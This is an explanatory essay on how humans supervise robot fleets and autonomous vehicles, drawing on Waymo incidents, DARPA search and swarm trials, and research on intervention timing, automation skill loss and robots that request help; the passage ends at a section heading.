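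Waymo's robotaxis faced an event of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited for an answer on congested streets, which made the congestion worse. Waymo paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

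Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but delays can grow quickly when many requests arrive together. If 700 cars ask for help in the same minute, and 70 people each need a minute per car, the last cars wait nine minutes. Spread over a day, the same requests would take each person ten minutes in total.

According to a comment from Stanford CIS, some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software and staff treat each car as a separate case. When the order matters, clearing the queue takes longer than an estimate based only on the number of cars and the time per car.

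Philip Koopman, the car safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The cars did what their designers intended. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, but the fleet had since grown too large for them. Human attention was in short supply, so Waymo retuned the cars to need less of it, sending them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

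This weakens the case for relying on a supervisor more than an ordinary delay would. A supervisor can deal with whatever the tuning missed if robots run into trouble one at a time, but robots in a fleet usually run the same software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse every other robot that meets it. A flood, blackout or software fault can produce hundreds of requests within minutes, so each robot gets less help just when the fleet needs it most. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argues that the episode shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

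### How many cars per member of staff

Waymo's latest disclosed ratio is about 43 cars per remote assistance worker on duty. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 in October. The same 70 people would then have 57 to 64 cars each, but Waymo may well have hired more staff.

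These people answer questions sent by the cars, and each car's software can use or reject the answer. Unlike the supervisor of a search team, they don't watch the cars or plan their routes, so they don't need to keep track of 43 cars between requests. But whoever answers has probably not seen the car before and has to work out its situation from scratch.

By Waymo's figures, its staff could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride, even if they never paused. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 700,000 minutes of attention a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The actual average must be lower, because the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, and because cars would wait constantly if staff had no spare time.

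Nobody outside the companies can say how much lower. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that he asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all refused to answer. Without that figure, a ratio of 43 to 1 could mean that the cars rarely need help or that the staff are stretched. The ratio also doesn't show how large a surge the staff could handle. Comparing companies by their ratios would be misleading too, because the work differs. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and someone driving one car cannot help another.

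A shared pool of staff can handle busy periods better than a single supervisor. If any of 70 people can answer any car, those who would otherwise be idle can help when Phoenix is busy. The benefit is greatest when requests arrive at random, and it shrinks when one event stops a large part of the fleet.

### A bottleneck before the robots start

Fan-out covers only robots that are already at work. Team CoSTAR's experience shows that one supervisor can become a bottleneck earlier, while preparing and launching them. The team had about 60 set-up and launch tasks for four robots, or about 15 per robot. If each task took the supervisor 20 seconds, each robot would need five minutes, and launching six would take half of the one-hour mission. The last robot would have only half an hour to explore, however long its neglect time.

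The same supervisor also had to check what the robots found. Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2021) note in *NeBula* that each team had 25 attempts to report 20 artifacts in the early rounds, so a careless check could waste an attempt.

A robot working beyond radio range takes none of the supervisor's attention while it is away, but it returns with everything it has collected since for the supervisor to review. If two robots return together, the supervisor has two backlogs to review at once. Fan-out predicts little about such a mission because the radio network determines when the supervisor can interact with a robot.

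CoSTAR's Copilot software later took over most of the launch work, but supervising the robots still adds to a person's workload. Directing only three or four robots raised the mental demand and time pressure on the supervisors in Brisbane.

### One person and a hundred vehicles

The largest field test of how many robots one person can supervise came from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" after studying two supervisors, whom the programme called swarm commanders, at its final exercise in November 2021.

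The vehicles were small drones and wheeled robots that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. They searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for things such as hostile people, explosives and medics. A vehicle that came too close to a hostile tag had to abandon its task until a medic revived it. The commander could not see the vehicles directly and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town.

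The commander seldom gave an order to a single vehicle. The commander might order an inspection of the outside of a building, and a central computer would pick suitable vehicles nearby. The team also prepared a mission plan in advance, and the commander could start a whole stage of it with one signal. In the session on 16 November, the plan began with eight orders that together launched vehicles all over the town.

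Shared orders explain most of the difference between five robots and a hundred. If a one-minute order sets ten vehicles to work, the interaction time per vehicle is six seconds, or 0.1 minutes. With the earlier example's neglect time of 7 minutes, the fan-out is 7 / 0.1 + 1 = 71. Drones also flew home by themselves when their batteries ran low or they finished their tasks, and with so many cheap vehicles, losing one mattered little. A search team with four expensive robots in four different passages has far fewer chances to give them all the same order.

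To measure workload, Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks turned these signals into a workload estimate every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

| Period | Estimates in overload | Share |
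|---|---|---|
| All 12 sessions | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, remainder | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday session | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, two commanders (one measured) | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

Adams and colleagues give the overall share as 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. No estimates fell in the underload range.

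The busiest period was the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible. The commander launched 74 real vehicles in that time, and many blocked one another near the launch area. The commander usually waited for vehicles to free themselves, but this time began giving extra orders to free them. The total of 103 includes simulated vehicles that the team added later.

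The longest spell of overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when hardly anything was moving. The radio network had failed repeatedly, the team was restarting its systems with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to give orders that didn't go through. The number of vehicles is therefore a poor guide to workload, because a hundred that follow a plan may take less work to supervise than a few that don't respond.

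The commanders' comments agree with this. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the computer to pick vehicles and had to select them one by one. Once, he had to pick out only the simulated drones, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people on the launch site. Another time, the positions on his display were at least half a minute old, and he called giving orders then "flying blind". Both commanders also said talking to colleagues added to their workload. One mentioned having to work out what a colleague was asking and then find his place in the virtual town again, which is the effort of switching that Olsen and Goodrich describe.

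In the last session, the two commanders worked together and divided the town between them. One said his workload fell because he trusted his colleague to look after the other half. The other said his workload rose because he had to explain what he was doing and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary.

The 3.1% is a rough estimate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average visual workload from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft, which could make the total workload estimate too low. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values around the average. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which could make the total too high. At the start of the session with visitors, the estimated physical workload was in the overload range for a commander who was barely moving.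 The minute-to-minute changes match what the commanders were doing and are more reliable than the overall percentage.

The two commanders had also helped build the system and had worked on it for four years. Other people changed the drones' batteries, watched for danger in the field and ran the central computer. The study shows that one expert with a crew can direct about a hundred vehicles and, for most of that time, not be overloaded. It doesn't compare the results with those of a smaller swarm, so it cannot show how much the extra vehicles achieved.

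### Autonomy that adapts to the supervisor

A computer that can estimate workload every few seconds could also take over some of the work when the load gets too high. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) tested a system that does this. The system uses the same kind of sensors and neural networks as the OFFSET study, which only measured the commanders' workload.

SAHRTA also predicts how well the person will perform a minute later, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction falls below 0.70, or three estimates in a row show overload, the system automates every task the person isn't working on. It hands the tasks back if the prediction rises above 0.85 or three estimates in a row show underload.

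The system can also change how it communicates. If the person is busy talking, it holds back an audible alert for five seconds and then uses a visual one. If the person's hands are busy, it may let them answer by voice.

Eighteen people took part in a simulation of supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. They had to keep a marker centred with a joystick, reset warning lights, manage fuel tanks and answer radio calls. The screens were spread around a table so that participants had to walk between them. Ten people worked without adaptation, and the other eight each used two versions of the adaptive system. The table shows average performance during the overload periods.

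| What the system could change | Performance under overload |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 |
| Automation only | 0.77 |
| Communication only | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.66 |

Automation seems to have helped most, but the score left out any task the computer had taken over. People with automation were therefore scored on fewer tasks, and Heard and colleagues warn against comparing those figures directly. The comparison between 0.56 and 0.72 avoids this problem because both groups had the same tasks. But in that comparison, answering by voice was easier and more reliable than it would be in practice, because the system had no real speech recognition and accepted whatever people said into the microphone as the correct radio setting.

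People who used the system did report a lower workload during the overload periods, averaging 15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, against 18.7 without it. The difference did not appear in the two groups' NASA-TLX scores (60.2 and 60.0), because that questionnaire was given after the session and covered all of it in a single rating.

Nobody in this trial supervised a robot team, and deciding when to hand over control is harder with a team. Switching too often can add to the workload, Heard and colleagues note, because the person has to keep checking who is doing what. A system that reconsiders only every five minutes could leave someone overloaded for that long. SAHRTA waits for three estimates, or about 15 seconds, but Heard and colleagues think the right interval will vary by task.

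Giving robots more autonomy when their supervisor is overloaded also assumes that they can handle the tasks they take over. That is reasonable if the supervisor has too many routine tasks. But if the overload comes from several robots meeting something their software can't handle, more autonomy would remove human judgement where it is most useful. Extra automation would probably have made little difference during the longest overload at Fort Campbell, because the commander was struggling with a broken network rather than too many vehicles.

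## When does a human override make matters worse?

Supervisors sometimes damage the robots they are trying to help. One of the two supervisors in the Brisbane trials told Robinson and colleagues that, during an earlier cave run, he and another supervisor lost confidence in the autonomy and took manual control. In doing so, he said, "we caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware".

He did not explain how it happened, but driving by camera probably makes a rollover more likely. CSIRO's software assesses the ground using a lidar map, but a person at a joystick relies mostly on a flat picture, and a cave has no horizon to show how far the robot is leaning. Supervisors also tend to take over when a robot is already somewhere difficult, because that is when they lose confidence in it.

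For the same reason, the supervisors may deserve less blame than he gave them. A robot in a position that alarmed two experts might have rolled over anyway, and nobody tested it on the same slope without them. He also said that the autonomy had improved greatly in the six to 12 months before the Brisbane trials, so he was comparing his old decision with newer software.

Not intervening has risks too. During an unsupervised run in Brisbane, a supervisor watched a Spot robot walk onto grass and fall. He said he would have moved it away, but he was not sure that would have prevented the fall.

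### Stepping in too early

Both of those supervisors were experts. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared 27 people with different amounts of experience. Each person supervised a simulated version of CSIRO's large tracked robot as it explored four tunnel maps, and could intervene once per map by placing a waypoint.

The researchers recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so everyone saw the same run until they stepped in. Each map contained a planned failure, such as a narrow tunnel where the robot got stuck. The reference time for stepping in was ten seconds after the robot got stuck. After a person placed a waypoint, the researchers continued the simulation and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered when nobody intervened.

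| Group | People | When they stepped in | Area covered, compared with the robot alone | Average confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | earliest | no significant difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | closer to the failure | larger | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | closer to the failure | largest | 6.8 |

Novices' help therefore made little difference overall, and some of their interventions reduced the area covered. They were still as confident as the experts, although only 19 of the 27 people gave confidence ratings. Confidence would therefore be a poor way for a company to choose which staff can take over robots.

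Most people, whatever their experience, placed the waypoint close to the robot. The experts were better at choosing which way the robot should face on arrival, and pointed it away from the trouble. On the first map, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the narrow tunnel.

Novices also reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still beside a wall, but a robot that is about to recover shows the same signs. Suppose a robot halts and recovers by itself 20 times an hour, and gets stuck another two times. A supervisor who steps in at every halt is right 2 times in 22, or 9% of the time. If better software reduces the stuck cases to one every five hours but leaves the harmless halts unchanged, the same supervisor is right only 1% of the time. Early rescues thus become less useful as the autonomy improves. One intermediate participant made it a rule to wait 10 to 20 seconds, because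 the robot sometimes recovered in that time.

On the third map, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Few people noticed and corrected this. Those who had already used their one intervention could not correct it, so the experiment's rules may have made people look worse than they would in a real mission.

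The published statistics also make the differences between the groups look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues appear to have treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them. The robot seems to have run alone only once per map, and there were only five experts, so the ranking is plausible but far from settled.

### Errors under time pressure

Experts make serious mistakes too when they are in a hurry. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, teams had an hour to get a robot, often a humanoid, through disaster-response tasks that included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators worked remotely over a link that DARPA deliberately degraded. If the robot fell and needed people to pick it up, the team lost ten minutes.

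In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own reports of what went wrong. All of the top six teams had made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset (people physically helping the robot). They found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but people made mistakes when they tried to finish tasks quickly.

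The WPI-CMU team had told its operators not to hurry. It finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit, and its robot never fell. The operators of CHIMP, a robot from another Carnegie Mellon team, were aiming for a fast time, and CHIMP fell. The comparison supports the time-pressure explanation, but it comes from WPI-CMU, one side of a dispute between the two teams, and the robots were very different.

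A count of operator errors can also mislead, because it leaves out the errors that operators prevented. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people contributed to more than half of robot failures. Suppose a supervisor steps in 20 times, rescues the robot 12 times, makes no difference six times and knocks it over twice. If the robot has no other falls, the supervisor has caused every recorded fall, yet the team is still far better off with him. Atkeson and colleagues consider the operators responsible for the robots' good performance and for many of the failures. No robot at the finals worked without an operator, so the event cannot show how the robots would have done alone.

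Some teams wrote software to catch errors before they caused a fall. It relied on the capture point, the spot on the ground where a robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. For a simple model of a standing robot, this is

capture point = c + v × √(h / g)

where c is the point on the ground below the robot's centre of mass, v is how fast the centre of mass is moving, h is its height, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is one metre up and drifts forward at 10 centimetres per second, the capture point lies about 3 centimetres ahead of c. When it leaves the area covered by the feet, the robot has to take a step or fall.

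*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the team from IHMC, a Florida research institute, used this measure. If the capture point was off by about 2 centimetres while the robot used its arms, the operator heard beeps that sped up as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms. This prevented some falls when the robot was pushing too hard against a wall. The operators no longer had to check every movement three times for collisions. IHMC reported that its robot then walked faster and fell less often, because the operators' attitude had changed.

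WPI-CMU's software added an estimate of any outside force to the calculation and froze the robot if a fall looked likely. This saved the robot twice at the finals. In one case, a forearm failed during drilling, which wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped the arm while the robot kept its balance. A person could not have reacted quickly enough to stop the fall. The software had no plan for what to do next, but the operator then had time to work out a recovery.

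### Orders that come before a swarm has settled

An order can also do harm if the supervisor gives it too soon after the previous one. A group of robots may do better if the supervisor leaves it alone for a while after an order, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. The idea comes from work on swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours.

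In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field to find targets. A person could order the whole swarm to head in a given direction. Each robot received the direction with a random error, then corrected its heading every two seconds by averaging it with its neighbours' headings.

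Each new order brings back the errors in the robots' headings. Suppose the headings spread over 40 degrees after an order, and each two-second round of averaging halves the spread. After ten seconds it is just over 1 degree. If a supervisor gives a new order every four seconds, the spread never falls below 10 degrees and the swarm begins to break up. The break-up matters because a target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once.

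Walker and colleagues tested each person with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of where the robots would probably be. The table gives the averages. Connectivity is zero for a swarm that has split up and rises as more robots are close enough to sense one another.

| Condition | Orders given | Connectivity | Targets found (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
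| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

People who had to wait to see the effect of an order gave fewer orders, and their swarms held together better. But they didn't find more targets, and without the prediction they found significantly fewer than people who could intervene at once. The experiment is good evidence that frequent orders disrupt a swarm, but only weak evidence that they make a search less successful.

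The mathematical case is stronger. Let t be the time at which the supervisor gives an order and T(t) the time the swarm then needs to reach the desired state. Waiting pays if, for some later t,

t + T(t) < T(0)

If a swarm takes 60 seconds to carry out an order given now, but only 30 seconds to carry out the same order given ten seconds later, waiting saves 20 seconds. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this benefit from waiting, called neglect benevolence, exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to give the order. They suggested that software could calculate this moment for the operator, since people are not good at estimating it.

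A year later, some of the same researchers found that participants who practised changing a swarm's shape learned to time their input close to the best moment (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*). Displays that showed how far the robots had come towards agreement improved their timing further.

The supervisor of a four-robot search team can make a mistake similar to averaging headings by redirecting robots partway through a drive. If the supervisor sets a new priority region and a robot turns round four minutes into a five-minute drive to a frontier, the team has wasted those four minutes, plus any time it takes to drive back. Two changes of mind in a row could waste more time than sticking with a mediocre plan.

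### Why rare intervention makes people worse at it

Supervisors time their interventions better with practice, but they get less practice as robots improve. Suppose one person supervises eight robots that each need help once an hour. In a six-hour shift, that person intervenes 48 times. If engineers make the robots a hundred times more reliable, the same person intervenes about once every two shifts. Engineers will also have fixed the common and familiar problems first, so the remaining ones are those the supervisor has practised least.

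The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. Operators lose skills they don't use and understand a process less well if they seldom control it. They also have to watch for faults for hours, which people do badly when little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which least often need intervention, may require the most investment in training.

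Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. In their experiment, people made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those who had relied on automation made decisions more slowly and had poorer situation awareness, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively working out what to do to passively following the system.

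In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on the effects of automation. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it did worse and had poorer situation awareness. The harm seemed most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Robots that pick their own tasks are well past that point, so a supervisor who directs them by priority regions has a lighter workload but takes on this risk.

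Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, and the results may not carry over to professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and not found it. Some skills may also fade faster than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator in 2014, the pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If robot supervisors are similar, they will still be able to steer a robot after months without practice, but may struggle to work out where it is and what has gone wrong.

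The supervisors in the search trials were busy checking finds and directing robots, so Bainbridge's warning about monitoring fits a quiet warehouse or a long patrol better than a half-hour search. Even so, one Brisbane supervisor admitted that he reported some finds late because he was "distracted by robots doing cool things".

### A wrong answer beside a school bus

Waymo's remote staff don't have to watch for trouble, but they haven't been following the scene when a car sends them a question. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), video showed that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

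According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The agent may not have seen the signals clearly, or may have taken the passing vehicle as a sign that the bus was not loading. Whatever the reason, the car had been behaving correctly until the agent overrode it. The question also gave the agent a lot of influence, because a one-word answer could release the car.

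However, the software was also at fault. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The defect could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by November 2025, but most of the incidents known to the US road safety regulator happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether the update had been adequate.

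The car in Austin might therefore have passed the bus even if nobody had answered. This makes it harder to blame the agent for the outcome, but it doesn't strengthen the case for supervision. A person is supposed to catch the situations that the software gets wrong, and school buses were a known weakness. Here the car referred the right uncertainty to the agent, who misjudged it.

### Training people to hold back

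The simplest remedy is to train supervisors better, and much of the evidence supports this. In Jiang and colleagues' study, people with robotics experience improved on the robot's performance, even the intermediates, who had never used the simulator. But the study compared people who already differed in background, so it doesn't show that a training course would turn a novice into an expert.

According to Tranzatto and colleagues, Team CERBERUS also had trouble with operator errors, which made up a significant share of its mistakes in the first two rounds of the Subterranean Challenge. They blame the pressure of the competition, the need to control several robots through several computers, and too little practice in unfamiliar places. The team improved its interface before the final, which it won. Its robots had improved as well, so it is hard to tell from the win how much the new interface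 contributed.

Boston Engineering led a study for DARPA of how people and robots worked together at the 2015 finals. Teams that trained heavily and simulated an action before carrying it out were over 2.5 times more successful at completing tasks than teams that did neither. Simulation can help the operator notice a bad command before the robot carries it out. However, the teams that had time to train may also have had better robots. Success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used, so giving operators less to do did not make up for a lack of preparation.

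Some operators at those finals made errors even after months of training. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and a supervisor is there to handle unanticipated situations. Training can teach general habits, such as stopping a robot before trying to understand its problem, but it cannot cover every problem.

Supervisors can also learn by watching robots work without being allowed to help. One of the Brisbane supervisors recommended this for newcomers. He said he and a colleague had long struggled with the urge to take over, "because you don't trust them", and that seeing what the robots could do alone would help a new person resist it. Watching would also show newcomers how long a robot usually takes to recover, which the novices in Jiang and colleagues' study seemed not to know.

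So far the evidence for this comes mainly from two experts' self-reports. Their results don't show an improvement, but there was little room for one because their supervised teams had already found nearly every object on the first course. Watching robots succeed could also make a supervisor trust them too much. A better training programme would include runs in which the robots fail, so that newcomers learn to tell successful runs from failing ones.

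### Limiting what an override can do

Since training won't remove every error, designers can also limit the damage an error does. Suppose a supervisor is right with probability q. A correct override gains g, and a wrong one loses l. Overriding is worth it on average if

q × g > (1 − q) × l, or q > l / (g + l)

If a correct waypoint would gain three objects and a wrong one would waste enough time to lose one, the supervisor needs to be right only a quarter of the time to break even. If driving a robot down a steep slope would also gain three objects, but a mistake would wreck the robot and lose nine, the supervisor needs to be right three quarters of the time. It therefore makes sense to let supervisors give reversible orders freely and to add checks to irreversible ones.

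The school-bus case would call for a very strict check, because passing the bus could kill a child and would save only a minute or two. Waymo could keep a car waiting if one agent answers "yes", but require more than one "no" before sending it past a bus. Two agents who are each wrong once in 100 answers would both be wrong once in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but they would not be, because both agents would be looking at the same pictures.

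In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated limits of a different kind. Their swarm imitates honeybees choosing a nest. Robots leave a hub, assess possible sites, and return to recruit others. The operator can place a beacon on the map. A weak beacon attracts only robots that are already exploring nearby. A strong one also sends robots out from the hub and makes them ignore sites elsewhere.

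In one test, the best site lay behind traps that destroyed any robot entering them, and the simulated operator, who did not know about the traps, kept calling robots towards it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one. In another test, an operator with false information could use the strong beacon to make the swarm settle on any site, while the swarm chose the best site more often with the weak beacon.

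The weak beacon also restricts an operator who is right. The beacon works mainly at the start, because few robots are still exploring later, so an operator who learns something important halfway through can do little about it. In the 2021 final, Team MARBLE could have lost up to eight of its 18 points if its software had been able to reject the supervisor's joystick commands.

A compromise is to offer supervisors a set of ready-made manoeuvres. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people moved a swarm using a helper robot that herded it like a sheepdog. They performed better and reported a lower workload when they chose preset manoeuvres than when they drove the helper directly. Direct driving also gave less consistent results when the swarm was unstable. Some participants still asked for a way to override the presets and take direct control. Designers who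 allow this could keep the safeguards on by default and have the supervisor switch them off deliberately, one robot at a time.

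## Should the robot ask for help, or should the person watch for trouble?

Supervisors would misjudge fewer halts if a robot could signal that it needed help. In most search trials, the person watches the robots and decides alone when to step in. The robot can instead alert the person, who still makes the decision. In a third arrangement, called mixed initiative, either the person or the software can change the robot's level of autonomy during the task, for example from joystick control to autonomous driving.

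### When the software can take control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, built a mixed-initiative system for a small wheeled robot. The person could press a button to switch between joystick and autonomous driving. The software could also switch, in either direction, when the robot fell behind.

To tell whether the robot was behind, a planner with an ideal view of the world, free of unexpected obstacles and sensor noise, calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The shortfall in speed at each update was the error e, which the software smoothed:

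Eₜ = 0.06 × eₜ + 0.94 × Eₜ₋₁

The error could not exceed 0.1 metres per second, and the software switched when the smoothed error, E, reached about 0.07. E passes 0.07 after 20 updates if the error jumps to 0.1 and stays there, but never reaches it if the error stays at 0.05. The software did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably trying to get out of a tight spot. Chiou and colleagues chose the smoothing factor of 0.06 and the threshold of 0.07 to match the moments when people in an earlier experiment had switched.

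They tested the system twice. In a simulation, 16 people drove a robot through a maze-like course and back, with artificial noise added to its laser readings at one point and a puzzle for the driver at another. In a university building, 12 people drove a real robot to search for stuffed animals that represented victims, and marked what they found on a floor plan.

| Test | Who could switch | Driving time (s) | NASA-TLX |
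|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | person only | 418.5 | 43.6 |
| Simulation | software only | 392.3 | 28.9 |
| Simulation | either | 374.2 | 33.2 |
| Real robot | nobody (joystick only) | 366.3 | 38.9 |
| Real robot | person only | 327.9 | 25.9 |
| Real robot | either | 349.5 | 29.9 |

Mixed initiative was fastest in the simulation. Practice may explain part of the lead, because the same people had done the person-only runs seven months earlier. With the real robot, people who could switch modes themselves did clearly better than those who had only the joystick. Mixed initiative, which also let the software switch modes, was not clearly better than either.

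Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a "conflict for control". Some drivers left the planned route to read a hazard sign more closely. The software registered lost progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the driver switched back. The counts fit this explanation. Drivers made about nine switches per run when only they could switch, and nearly 12 when the software could switch too. The software made another 3.4 per run, so most of the drivers' extra switches may have been to undo its decisions.

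An alert avoids this conflict because it leaves the decision to the person. But nothing happens while the person is busy, and that is when the software's switches were most useful in the simulation. One participant said that if he neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

### Alerts with fixed thresholds

The simplest alerts compare the robot's progress with a fixed threshold. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used two such alerts for an exploring robot. The robot sent a "stuck" alert if it had moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds. It sent an "inefficiency" alert if the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds, for example because the robot kept driving over ground it had already explored.

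Rules this simple would probably have caught two of the worst delays in the search trials. The stuck alert would have reported the robot beyond the narrow gap in Brisbane, and the inefficiency alert would have reported MARBLE's stalled exploration at the fog.

The same rules also produce false alarms. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second through 15 metres of mapped corridor, on its way to a new passage, sets off the inefficiency alert although nothing is wrong. A 20-second window would prevent that alert but take twice as long to reveal a robot driving in circles. Jiang and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying many combinations on practice runs, so the alerts depend on tuning as much as the robot's driving does.

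Fixed thresholds also ignore whether a person could do anything useful. An alert is worth sending if

h − a > c

where h is the progress the robot would make with help, a is the progress it would make alone, and c is what the interruption costs the supervisor's other work. A robot with a broken wheel has an a of zero, but its h is zero too, so it should not keep calling. The stuck rule estimates only a, and only roughly.

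### Learning when an alert pays

Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to decide when the robot should send an alert. The network receives a recent history of the robot's speed, change of position, explored area and time since the last alert, along with maps of nearby obstacles. It estimates the total future reward of sending an alert now and of carrying on, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate.

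The network also predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make by itself and how much a person's help would achieve. Learning to make these predictions, which correspond to a and h, improves the internal summary from which the network calculates its reward estimates. The predictions do not trigger alerts directly.

The reward during training depended on what followed each decision:

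| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grew | +1 |
| The explored area did not grow | −1 |
| Alert, the person helped, and the area grew by Δ | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) |
| Alert, the person helped, but the area did not grow | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helped, and the robot made progress anyway | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helped, and the robot stayed stuck | +1 |

Help that barely enlarges the map earns about 6 points, and no amount of growth can earn more than 11, so the reward depends more on whether help worked than on how much it achieved. The reward also credits help with progress the robot might have made alone. To check how serious this was, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the credit was at least partly deserved.

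The network learned from logs of 134 simulated runs from the earlier study that compared novices with experts, and from artificial interventions modelled on those people. It never drove a robot during training. A network that learns only from records can overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in them, because it cannot test those actions. The training therefore included a penalty that lowered the estimated value of such actions.

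In simulated tests on new maps, the robot explored 232 square metres with the learned alerts and expert-like help, compared with 199 using the fixed thresholds. With novice-like help, the figures were 217 and 190. Jiang and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, sending an alert when the robot's predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and the predicted benefit from help was above 0.2. Under this rule, the robot explored 219 square metres with expert-like help and 205 with novice-like help. The two predictions alone therefore produced more than half of the gain over fixed thresholds, without the more elaborate weighing of future rewards.

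### Twenty people and a Spot

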